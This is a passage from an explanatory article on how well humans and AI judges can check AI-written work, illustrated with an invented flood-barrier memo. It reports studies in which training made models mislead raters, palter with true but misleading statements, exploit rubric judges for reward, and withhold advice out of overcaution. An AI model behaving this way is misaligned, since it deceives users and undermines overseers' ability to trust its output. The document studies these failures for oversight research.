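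The proof also assumes that the human's final judgements are correct, which may be optimistic given how people responded to jargon in the detective debates. The first version of the main theorem had an error, which the July 2026 revision corrects by redefining stability. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

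### Consistency

A judge can also look for contradictions by questioning one model several times:

1. The judge asks for the same information in different ways, in separate sessions so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
2. The judge compares the answers.
3. If two of them contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the judge investigates or lowers the grade.

For the flood memo, the judge might ask how much the neighbour's barrier saves each year, then separately ask what the damage would have been without it. Suppose the model answers $400,000 to the first question and "about $300,000, because of the dry weather" to the second. These answers conflict because damage with the barrier was also $300,000, so the second answer means the barrier saved almost nothing.

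Barnes and Christiano built a similar check into debate. They save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no access to what was said after the statement, so it can't reinterpret the statement to fit the later debate.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether comparing answers makes mistakes easier to see. A model compared an explanation with several alternative answers to the same question, then rewrote the explanation to point out the disagreements. On maths problems, rewriting raised the explanations' score by 2 to 8 points for every model tested. On factual questions, the effect ranged from a 4-point gain to a 7-point loss, and explanations improved consistently only when a stronger model checked the individual facts. They suggest that calculations can be checked against each other, while each factual claim needs its own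 evidence.

As with forecasts, answers can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. It gets 80 right every time, gives varying wrong answers to ten, and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the last ten. A consistency check flags the ten questions with varying answers and passes the other 90, 11% of which have wrong answers. That is better than the original 20%, but asking each question another hundred times wouldn't lower it further.

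### Scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction applies a similar idea to several judges. It scores each judge's answers by how they relate to the others' answers, so it works without anyone knowing which are right. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Reciprocal scoring of forecasts uses a related principle.

Simply paying judges to agree would be a mistake, because they could all call every memo good. One later version therefore uses

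score = agreement on the same memo − agreement on different memos

Suppose two judges grade many memos, half of which are good:

| How both judges grade | Same memo | Different memos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They read carefully and are each right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| They guess | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| They call every memo good | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| They call the longer half good | 100% | 50% | 50 |

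The method works in the first three rows, where careful reading scores higher than both kinds of laziness. The first row assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. But the method rewards any signal the judges share, including a shared error. In the last row, the judges ignore quality altogether and get the best score, because length is easier to agree on.

Good model judges share errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best single judge correctly assessed answers 89.55% of the time, and the best jury of three reached 89.61%. Three judges as accurate as the best one, but with independent errors, would have reached about 97% by majority vote.

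Mixing different models can help. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, some model judges began with a planted false belief and others with a true one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but didn't help panels of copies of one model. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so if the published reports all credit the barrier, a varied panel may too.

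### What each procedure could find in the flood memo

Nobody has run these procedures on the invented memo, but their strengths and weaknesses suggest what each could do.

| Fault | Critique | Debate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the barrier with the fall in damage | Can name the dry decade for the judge to check | Also lets the author reply | Works only if the model's answers about the weather conflict |
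| Counts one dataset three times | Can name the dataset for the judge to look up | Adds little | Unlikely to help |
| Leaves out the hospital | Works if the critic knows about it | Gives an opponent a reason to look for it | Works only if some answers mention it |
| Puts property before evacuation time | Can point out the choice | Can present both sides | Can show that the ranking changes with the wording |
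| Predicts payback in 30 years | Can attack the assumptions | Can compare rival assumptions | Can expose contradictory forecasts |

Critique looks most useful for the first three faults, because it gives the judge something specific to check. A judge who hasn't considered the weather would need a research project to find out why damage fell. Once a critic mentions a dry decade, the judge can look up the rainfall records. The judge can confirm the hospital on a map just as quickly.

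The critic still has to think of the fault. A critic trained on the same reports as the memo's author may overlook the hospital too, so the judge could infer little from its silence. It would probably help to have the critic list what a flood assessment should cover before it reads the memo, as listing the facts helped with clinical notes.

Debate would be worth the extra effort mainly where the first objection has a serious answer. The memo's author might reply that damage also fell in the neighbour's two wettest years, and a judge would want to hear that before rejecting the barrier. For the dataset, one critique and a look at the three reports would be enough.

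None of the procedures can settle the last two faults. A debate could show the council what it would give up by choosing houses over escape routes, but people with different priorities could still choose differently. A critic could show that the 30-year forecast is based on a dry decade. That is a good reason to reject the memo's argument, but the barrier might still pay for itself in 30 years if those years are wet enough.

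## What training does when only part of an output is checked

A judge who overlooks the missing hospital approves one bad memo, but if a developer trains a model on that judge's grades, later memos may also leave out hospitals and argue more convincingly for the barrier. Whether training makes the unchecked part of the work worse depends on whether that part competes with the checked part for effort or relies on the same skills.

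### Two parts of quality

Suppose the real quality of a memo is C + U. C is whatever external checks can settle, such as figures and citations. U is the remainder, such as how well the memo weighs its sources. The reward is

reward = C + I

where I is the rater's impression of U. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

In the first case, the model has to divide its effort. It has 100 units of work, puts c of them into the checkable part and u into the rest, and gets diminishing returns from both:

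C = √c and U = √u

If the rater notices only half of U, then I = ½U. Quality is highest when the model splits its work evenly between the checked and unchecked parts, but the reward is highest when it puts 80 units of work into the checked part (c) and 20 into the unchecked part (u).

The model may also be able to improve the impression directly, with a confident tone or tidy headings. Suppose p units of this polish add √p to I without improving quality. The reward is then highest when c and p are both about 44 and u is about 11.

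| Division of work | C | U | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no polish | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| Highest reward without polish | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Highest reward with polish | 6.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

In the last row, even the checkable part is worse than under an even split.

In the second case, one skill improves both parts of the output. A model that learns to read its sources closely will miscopy fewer figures and also notice when three reports share a dataset. Let k be the level of this skill, with C = 6k and U = 4k. If the rater again notices half of U, raising k from 1 to 1.5 raises the reward from 8 to 12 and quality from 10 to 15. U would rise even if the reward ignored it, because the model can raise C only by raising k.

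The reward rises in both cases, and C often does too. To tell them apart, a developer needs a measure of U that wasn't used in training. Experts with plenty of time could compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which are which, or a judge could apply criteria held back from training. If that measure falls while the reward rises, the model is probably shifting effort or adding polish. The developer can also train two copies of the model on the same prompts with different rewards, which helps show whether the reward is responsible.

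### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training improves answers or only makes them look better. They had models answer questions about long stories and solve programming problems, both with known answers. Raters had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes for each program.

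For the stories, the team tried a task-specific reward model and one based on general chat preferences. For the programs, the team rewarded code only for passing the two easiest tests, because the raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
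| Stories, general | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

When Wen and colleagues trained models to win raters' approval, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, but correctness barely changed. Some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote for them. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

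A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which didn't contain enough information to choose the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward could therefore depend on how convincing an argument sounded, but hardly on whether it was right.

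Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut short again, the newer model stayed near chance but did not get worse. They reran only one of the three settings and did not use human raters. They still think that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of those prompts were also cut short.

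The original experiment therefore has little bearing on RLHF when the reward model has the evidence it needs. It may be more relevant to the flood memo, where a judge without rainfall records can't tell a sound causal argument from a merely persuasive one.

### True statements that mislead

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI shopping assistants that had information about products while the customer could see only the price. It compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. In separate multiple-choice questions, the model's estimates of what was true changed less than its claims did.

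A checker with the product data could catch those false claims. Paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, would be harder to catch. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent after training, and more harmful. On the study's scale of how well purchases served customers, it lowered the score by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 afterwards. The effect of unverified claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

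A model judge decided which responses were paltering. It usually agreed with the majority of human labellers, but the labellers barely agreed with one another, so the labels are uncertain. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9%. But the shopping result suggests a risk in adding a fact-checker to a reward for satisfaction, a combination Liang and colleagues didn't test. The fact-checker would penalise false claims and leave paltering as a safer way to please the customer.

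### Precision and detail

A reward built mostly from external checks can also favour the wrong behaviour. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced FactGRPO, which rewards both precision and the number of supported claims, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on other factual requests. But supported facts per answer fell by about a tenth, from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on the other requests. The original FactGRPO paper reported gains in both measures, and the reproduction used only a tenth as much training, so the method itself may not cause the loss.

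Amatya and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the five methods. None was substantially more factual than the untrained model, though two seemed to improve on some measures:

- FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. Its training had favoured very short answers, and its biographies contained 0.4 supported facts on average.
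- FLAME's accuracy on the short questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because it declined more questions. Its accuracy over all the questions went from 3.4% to 3.2%.

The team trained each method only once, on a small model, so larger training runs could do better. But a developer who looked only at precision would have picked the model that wrote almost nothing.

### Collecting easy points on a rubric

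Rubrics bring some of the unchecked part of an output, U, into the reward by listing it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways this can go wrong. The judge may credit an answer for rubric items it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models regrade its answers.

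With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. During medical training, the share of newly credited items that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate judge, gpt-oss-120B, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of newly credited items, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

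Using a better judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

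*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds another cause in the way rubrics add up points. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

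An ordinary rubric gives an item the same points however hard it is to satisfy. A correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which any model can add. To measure this incentive before training, the team edited the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an additional specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

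The proposed remedy is to group related items and give points only if the answer satisfies every item in a group. If the model satisfies each of three items in a four-item group half the time, independently, then satisfying the fourth earns the group's points only one time in eight, so satisfying isolated easy items adds little to the score. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. With these changes, the model scored 36.8 instead of 26.0 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and did no worse on the ordinary rubric.

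The same study seems to include an example of C and U rising together. The team also trained models with ordinary rubrics for writing, and two model judges that were not given a rubric preferred the trained model's writing at least 98% of the time. In medicine, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers 66% and 94% of the time. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other usually preferred the untrained one. Without human experts, it is hard to know which was right.

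*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out rubric items during training. It also describes monitoring training by regrading answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge and looking for a growing gap between the two judges' scores. This should expose the weaker judge's mistakes, but it would miss problems the rubric doesn't cover, because both judges grade the same items.

### When the reward punishes only harmful statements

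Gringras suspects that lopsided rewards also explain the omissions in IatroBench, where models withheld advice from patients that they gave to doctors. Suppose a piece of advice helps 95% of patients and harms 5%, and the reward is +1 for helping, −30 for harming and 0 for refusing. Giving the advice then earns

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55

on average, so the model does better by refusing. If the reward also subtracted 2 points for leaving a patient without needed advice, answering would be the better choice. (These numbers are invented too.) Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because the law punishes them only for the tests they fail to order.

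The models' behaviour fits this explanation, but Gringras had no access to the rewards used in training. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between patients and doctors, but the rank correlation across five models was only 0.10. With so few models, a correlation of up to about 0.90 could have arisen by chance, so the result neither supports the explanation nor counts much against it. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties for omission, then measure both kinds of harm.

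### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A developer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
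5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The flood memo meets none of these conditions well. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks, and points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But Wei also observes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet the first four conditions, so a list of solved benchmarks would contain few hard-to-check tasks even if AI were good at them.

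The claim would matter less for work like the memo if skill learned on checkable tasks carried over to it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. They measured maths with competition problems and open-ended work with Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares the model's answers to varied requests with those of an early GPT-4.

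| Training | Maths score | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, answers checked | 79.8 | 64.2 |
| Maths problems, reward model | 78.8 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 76.6 |

Training only on checked maths answers produced 71% of the Arena-Hard gain from training on chat. A similar model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers still reached only 65.0, so more checkable data didn't close the gap. The model trained on chat never received a correct answer to a maths problem, but it improved at maths almost as much as the model trained on maths. This is some evidence against Wei's claim, at least at this scale.

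Much of the first jump on Arena-Hard may come from learning to give a complete answer at all, because the model had not previously been trained as an assistant. Arena-Hard also measures what a model judge prefers, which includes polish. Adjusting for length and formatting left a similar gap, with scores of 62.8 for checked maths and 77.0 for chat. But neither score measures whether a model would notice that three reports share a dataset.

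Evidence from a stronger model covers only coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks raised its scores on six outside coding benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. The improvement held even in agent software that wasn't used in training. The paper concludes that the model mostly learned "a way of finishing work" and little new subject knowledge. Habits such as testing work before handing it in could plausibly help with a policy memo, but the six benchmarks don't measure that.

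### Training on outcomes that arrive later

Some of U becomes checkable if the developer waits. For forecasts, a developer can avoid the wait by training on events that have already happened. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, using the eventual outcomes as the reward. The model matched or beat the accuracy of larger models such as OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. The approach needs many resolved questions, and information about the outcomes can leak into training, as it does in backtests.

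Another approach is to simulate the outcome. In *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the *Machine Bullshit* researchers, raters grade advice only after learning what would probably happen if the user followed it. Models trained this way helped users achieve their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings. The method should discourage paltering, because a customer who has bought the wrong television can give the assistant a low rating even if everything it said was true.

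A simulated shop only needs to show whether the television has the promised feature. To grade the flood memo, a simulator would have to predict flood damage with and without the barrier. If its designers based it on the neighbouring town's record, the simulator could attribute the effect of the dry decade to the barrier, and training would then reward memos for making the same mistake.

Judging memos by real outcomes would avoid that error, but outcomes arrive late, and a single one is weak evidence of the memo's quality. Suppose careful memos lead to good results 60% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. By the earlier calibration formula, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one would take about 194 independent outcomes.

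## How much of what matters stays unchecked

The checking procedure discarded 3 of the flood memo's 23 statements and caught none of its five faults. It therefore missed about an eighth of the memo if we count statements, and all of the faults. The council would probably prefer to measure what was missed by what is at stake, here $12 million and the safety of people near the river.

### The share of statements

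Song and colleagues used VeriScore to count the verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's responses to several kinds of request, and found large differences:

| Kind of request | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 |
| Conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations | 1.71 |
| Questions about history | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

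These ratios can exceed 1 because one sentence may contain several claims, so the 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of the sentences in shared conversations are checkable. For example, ten sentences would have a ratio of 0.9 if three contained three claims each and the other seven contained none.

Even when a claim is verifiable in principle, people may be unable to settle it. When people compared 320 of the extracted claims with search results, they judged 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and the other 42% inconclusive.

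Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Even after a model had revised the claims to make them verifiable, professional annotators found too little evidence to settle 29.2% of them and could not evaluate another 9.1%, for instance because they were opinions.

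The share was lower for investment memos. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings, then checked 77,272 claims against the same filings. Depending on the agent, 8% to 19% of the claims fell outside factual checking and another 5% to 11% remained unresolved. The instructions partly explain this result. They limited the agents to the filings and banned investment ratings, price targets and causal claims that the filings didn't support, although an investor would usually want some of this material.

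Evidence is also scarcer for some subjects than others. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. These counts can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not making more false claims about obscure subjects, because a false claim about something nobody has written about would also be counted as unverifiable.

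Some benchmarks leave out claims that are hard to check. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, sorts claims into six types and checks three of them against outside evidence. A high score on those three doesn't show how many claims fall into the unchecked types.

### Errors in measuring the checkable part

Even when an external check can settle a claim, the result depends on the checker and the evidence it receives. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that they fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%.

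Most of Opus 5's shortfall in fully supported claims came from the quotations it chose. When the team searched the guideline sections the model had read for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A judge who saw only the original quotations would have failed nearly half the claims for lack of evidence, even though that evidence was in the model's sources.

Two checkers can also disagree about the same evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarises Reddit comments. Two automatic verifiers compared 2,000 claims from its answers with the comments behind them. MiniCheck, a model built for this purpose, marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a GPT-4o-mini judge marked 11.0%. Both marked 8.7% as unsupported, and at least one marked 31.1%.

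The two verifiers agreed moderately (kappa of 0.42) when they looked only at the comments quoted in the answer. Kappa fell to 0.09 for unused comments from the same discussions. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat neither rate as a precise estimate. Both verifiers found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance, so the comparison between subjects may be more reliable than the rates.

A checker with a fairly high accuracy can still badly overstate a low error rate. If e is the true share of unsupported claims, d is the share of those that the checker flags, and f is its false-alarm rate, then

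measured rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

MiniCheck has an accuracy of 77.4% on a standard benchmark, averaged over supported and unsupported claims. If it was right 77.4% of the time on each kind of claim here, then d is 0.774, f is 0.226, and a measured rate of 28.8% corresponds to a true rate of about 11%. Roughly 70% of its flags would be false alarms. The corrected rate happens to be close to the other verifier's 11.0%, but that verifier makes mistakes too, and MiniCheck may be more or less accurate on Reddit comments than on the benchmark.

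Very strict checkers can leave a claim uncertified even when they find the right evidence for it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a checker that traces numbers in AI-written research papers back to the evidence behind them. It certified 23% of the claims, but the paper warns against reading the rest as failures. In 13 cases, the checker had found the right entry, but its score fell just below the threshold.

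Many documents can also contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. Luo and colleagues found that the filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The agent Codex made about 63 claims per memo, with an error rate of 1.77%. If its errors had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one (1 − (1 − 0.0177)^63). The actual figure was 37% because the errors clustered, as they did in GPT-5.5's chains of reasoning. Twenty-five of Codex's 360 memos contained six or more errors.

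One of Codex's memos gives Home Depot's building materials sales as $52.8 billion in a quarter when the company's total sales were $39.7 billion. The memo seems to mix a full-year figure with quarterly ones. A checker that only searched the filings for $52.8 billion could easily find it. To catch the mistake, the checker also has to match the period, which Luo and colleagues' program is meant to do.

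### The share of errors

Several earlier figures look like estimates of how many errors escape external checks. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM. Weak synthesis and unmet implicit requirements made up 45% to 50% of the failures in one set of research reports. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the code patches that passed automated tests.

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because each benchmark's builders chose both its tasks and which kinds of error to count. NOHARM used cases that doctors had found hard enough to send to a specialist. Luo and colleagues count a claim as an error only if a filing directly contradicts it, so by definition their checker can catch every kind of error they count. A memo that recommended the wrong company for bad reasons would have no errors on this measure.

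The share of errors that checks miss also depends on how evaluators divide them up. Suppose the flood memo had five wrong dates in addition to its five faults. Checks would then miss 5 of its 10 errors, or 50%. If the evaluator counted the hospital, its access road and its power supply as three omissions instead of one, checks would miss 7 of 12, or 58%, although the memo hadn't changed.

Omissions that no expert thinks of never enter the count, which probably makes the missed share look smaller than it is.

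The share of errors that external checks can't catch can rise even as a model's work improves. Suppose the work contains 100 errors, 80 of which such checks can catch. If the developer uses the checks to remove 72 of these, 28 errors remain, and the share that checks can't catch rises from 20% to 71%. Developers should therefore track the number of errors per task as well as this share.

### The share of value at stake

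Metrics that count statements give them all equal weight, whether they name a street or a hospital. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much this matters by editing model answers to 6,733 questions. In one version they removed the most important piece of information, so that an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, no longer mentioned the Apache. The average FActScore barely changed, going from 83.62 to 83.58 on open-ended questions and from 82.58 to 82.75 on questions with a single answer. Replacing the key fact with a false one lowered the score by only five or six points.

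An evaluator who wants to give important items more weight can calculate the remainder as

R = sum of (w × u) ÷ sum of w

where w is an item's importance and u is the chance that no external check settles it. Importance could mean how much the council would lose if that item were wrong. The items should include things the memo takes for granted, such as the independence of its three reports. Here is the formula applied to the flood memo, with invented numbers:

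| Item | Importance (w) | Chance that no check settles it (u) | w × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 factual claims, worth 1 each | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The barrier caused the fall in damage | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |
| The three reports are independent | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Nothing important is missing | 15 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Property matters more than evacuation time | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The barrier will pay for itself in 30 years | 15 | 1 | 15 |
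| Total | 80 | | 54 |

The remainder is 54 ÷ 80, or 68%, so most of what the council needs to get right can't be checked, even though most of the memo's statements can. If all 25 items had equal weight, the remainder would be 21%.

The formula can also show where extra checking would help. Perfect checks on all 20 factual claims would lower the remainder by about one percentage point. Looking up the rainfall records might reduce the uncertainty about the barrier's effect from 0.8 to 0.1, which would lower the remainder to 54%.

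The result depends heavily on the weights. Giving each factual claim a weight of 3 would make the remainder 47%. Wanner and colleagues had a model label claims by importance, but they say it isn't clear where numerical weights should come from. The formula also treats items as independent, though they often depend on each other. If the barrier's cost were really $20 million, the payback forecast would be wrong too, so the cost deserves more weight than a typical fact.

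Important claims aren't always the hardest to check. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 34% of the claims that directly answered the question remained unsettled, compared with 36% of the side claims and 66% of the irrelevant ones. Weighting direct answers eight times as heavily as side claims, and leaving out irrelevant claims, would lower the unsettled share from 38% to 34%. The questions were mostly factual, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, so the most important claim was usually a fact, whereas in the flood memo it is a recommendation. However, all six models the team tested checked direct answers less accurately than side claims.

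### What verification is worth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the difficulty of verification limits what AI work is worth to the economy as a whole. Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of automating the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

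where w is now an expert's wage, t is the time until events show whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler finds certain errors in milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment takes years to succeed or fail. Checking it may require only an afternoon's work, but whoever approves it stays responsible for those years, and the model counts this as part of the cost. Experience helps because an expert can often anticipate the outcome, but experts may also charge more.

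AI work counts as useful in the model only if it costs less than human work and somebody can afford to verify it. If s is the share of tasks that meet both conditions, then

capacity for measurable work = human work + s × AI work

If AI work grew from 100 units to 1,000 while s fell from 60% to 12%, useful AI work would only double, from 60 units to 120. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use much of the unverified work anyway, because each firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk.

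Prices from two of the studies above allow a rough comparison between the cost of generating a memo and the cost of checking it. Luo and colleagues estimate that Codex's 360 memos cost $543 to generate, or about $1.50 each. Niwa and colleagues paid human annotators about $7.50 to check one claim. At that rate, checking the 63 claims in an average Codex memo would cost about $470, more than 300 times as much as generating it. Claims about company filings may be quicker to check than claims about rumours, and a program can check many of them for far less. The $470 wouldn't cover a judgement on whether the company is a good investment.

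Unverified work can still be useful. Suppose 70% of unverified memos give good advice, which does 10 units of good, and the rest do 10 units of harm. Following them all would bring an average gain of 4 units per memo. If bad advice did 40 units of harm instead, the average would be a loss of 5. Verification is therefore most valuable where mistakes do the most harm, and a council can reasonably accept unchecked advice about the colour of a fence.

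The paper's main measure of risk, the "measurability gap", is also less informative than s. It is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can verify cheaply. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, but they may cover different tasks. The overlap, which is what matters, could be anywhere from 20% to 60% of all tasks.

These formulas don't give the actual value of s. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It used a model to score 17,951 tasks from American occupations on how easily developers could train AI to do them. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. The model rated the others on eight conditions, including how clearly someone can verify the result, and verification was one of the two conditions with the lowest ratings. Each occupation's score weights its tasks by importance. Executives' jobs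 averaged 34.2 out of 100, compared with 42.9 for mid-level jobs.

Salary data don't clearly show that the hardest work to check is also the most valuable. Jobs where language models could already save time but training is difficult pay $122,970 on average, compared with $93,783 for all jobs. But chief executives hold nearly half of those positions, and the study found no clear link between trainability and salary once it accounted for seniority. Salary is also a poor measure of what is at stake, since a junior engineer who misjudges a flood barrier can do far more damage than their salary would suggest.

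### Whether the remainder is shrinking or growing

Better tools will probably reduce how much stays unchecked. The clinical quotations improved greatly after a second search, and lists of facts helped judges find omissions in doctors' notes. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI also turns things nobody used to measure into data. An AI agent might soon collect rainfall and damage records for dozens of towns in minutes, which would have taken the council's staff weeks.

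Tools can help check some items in the flood memo much more than others. If they settled every question about the facts, the barrier's past effect, the three reports and the missing hospital, the unchecked share would fall from 68% to 31%. That 31% consists of the 30-year forecast and the choice between property and evacuation time.

More of what matters may go unchecked as people give AI longer and riskier tasks, which take more effort to check. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes how early use clustered around work that people can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code. Having AI check the harder tasks may not solve the problem, since model judges often share errors.

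Catalini and colleagues add that experts learn to check work by first doing it themselves. If AI takes over the junior jobs, fewer people will gain the experience they need to spot a bad conclusion. As one early sign, Murray reports that employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in roles exposed to AI. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that fewer people can now check the work well, and young people might learn the same skills in other ways.

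Both views could be right. Here is an invented example in which tools improve for every kind of task while the overall remainder grows:

| | Quick tasks | Open-ended tasks | Overall remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value today | 80% | 20% | |
| Remainder today | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of value later | 40% | 60% | |
| Remainder later | 8% | 50% | 33% |

The remainder falls within each kind of task, but people use AI for more of the work that is hard to check.

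We can't tell from existing counts whether this is happening. The inconclusive share was 42% in Song and colleagues' 2024 sample and 29% in Niwa and colleagues' 2026 sample, but the two teams used different questions, languages and rules for evidence. To measure a trend, researchers would need to regrade the same set of tasks every year with the same weights, and separately record which tasks people are giving to AI. The regrading would show whether the tools are improving, and the task record would show whether people are moving to harder work faster than the tools improve.
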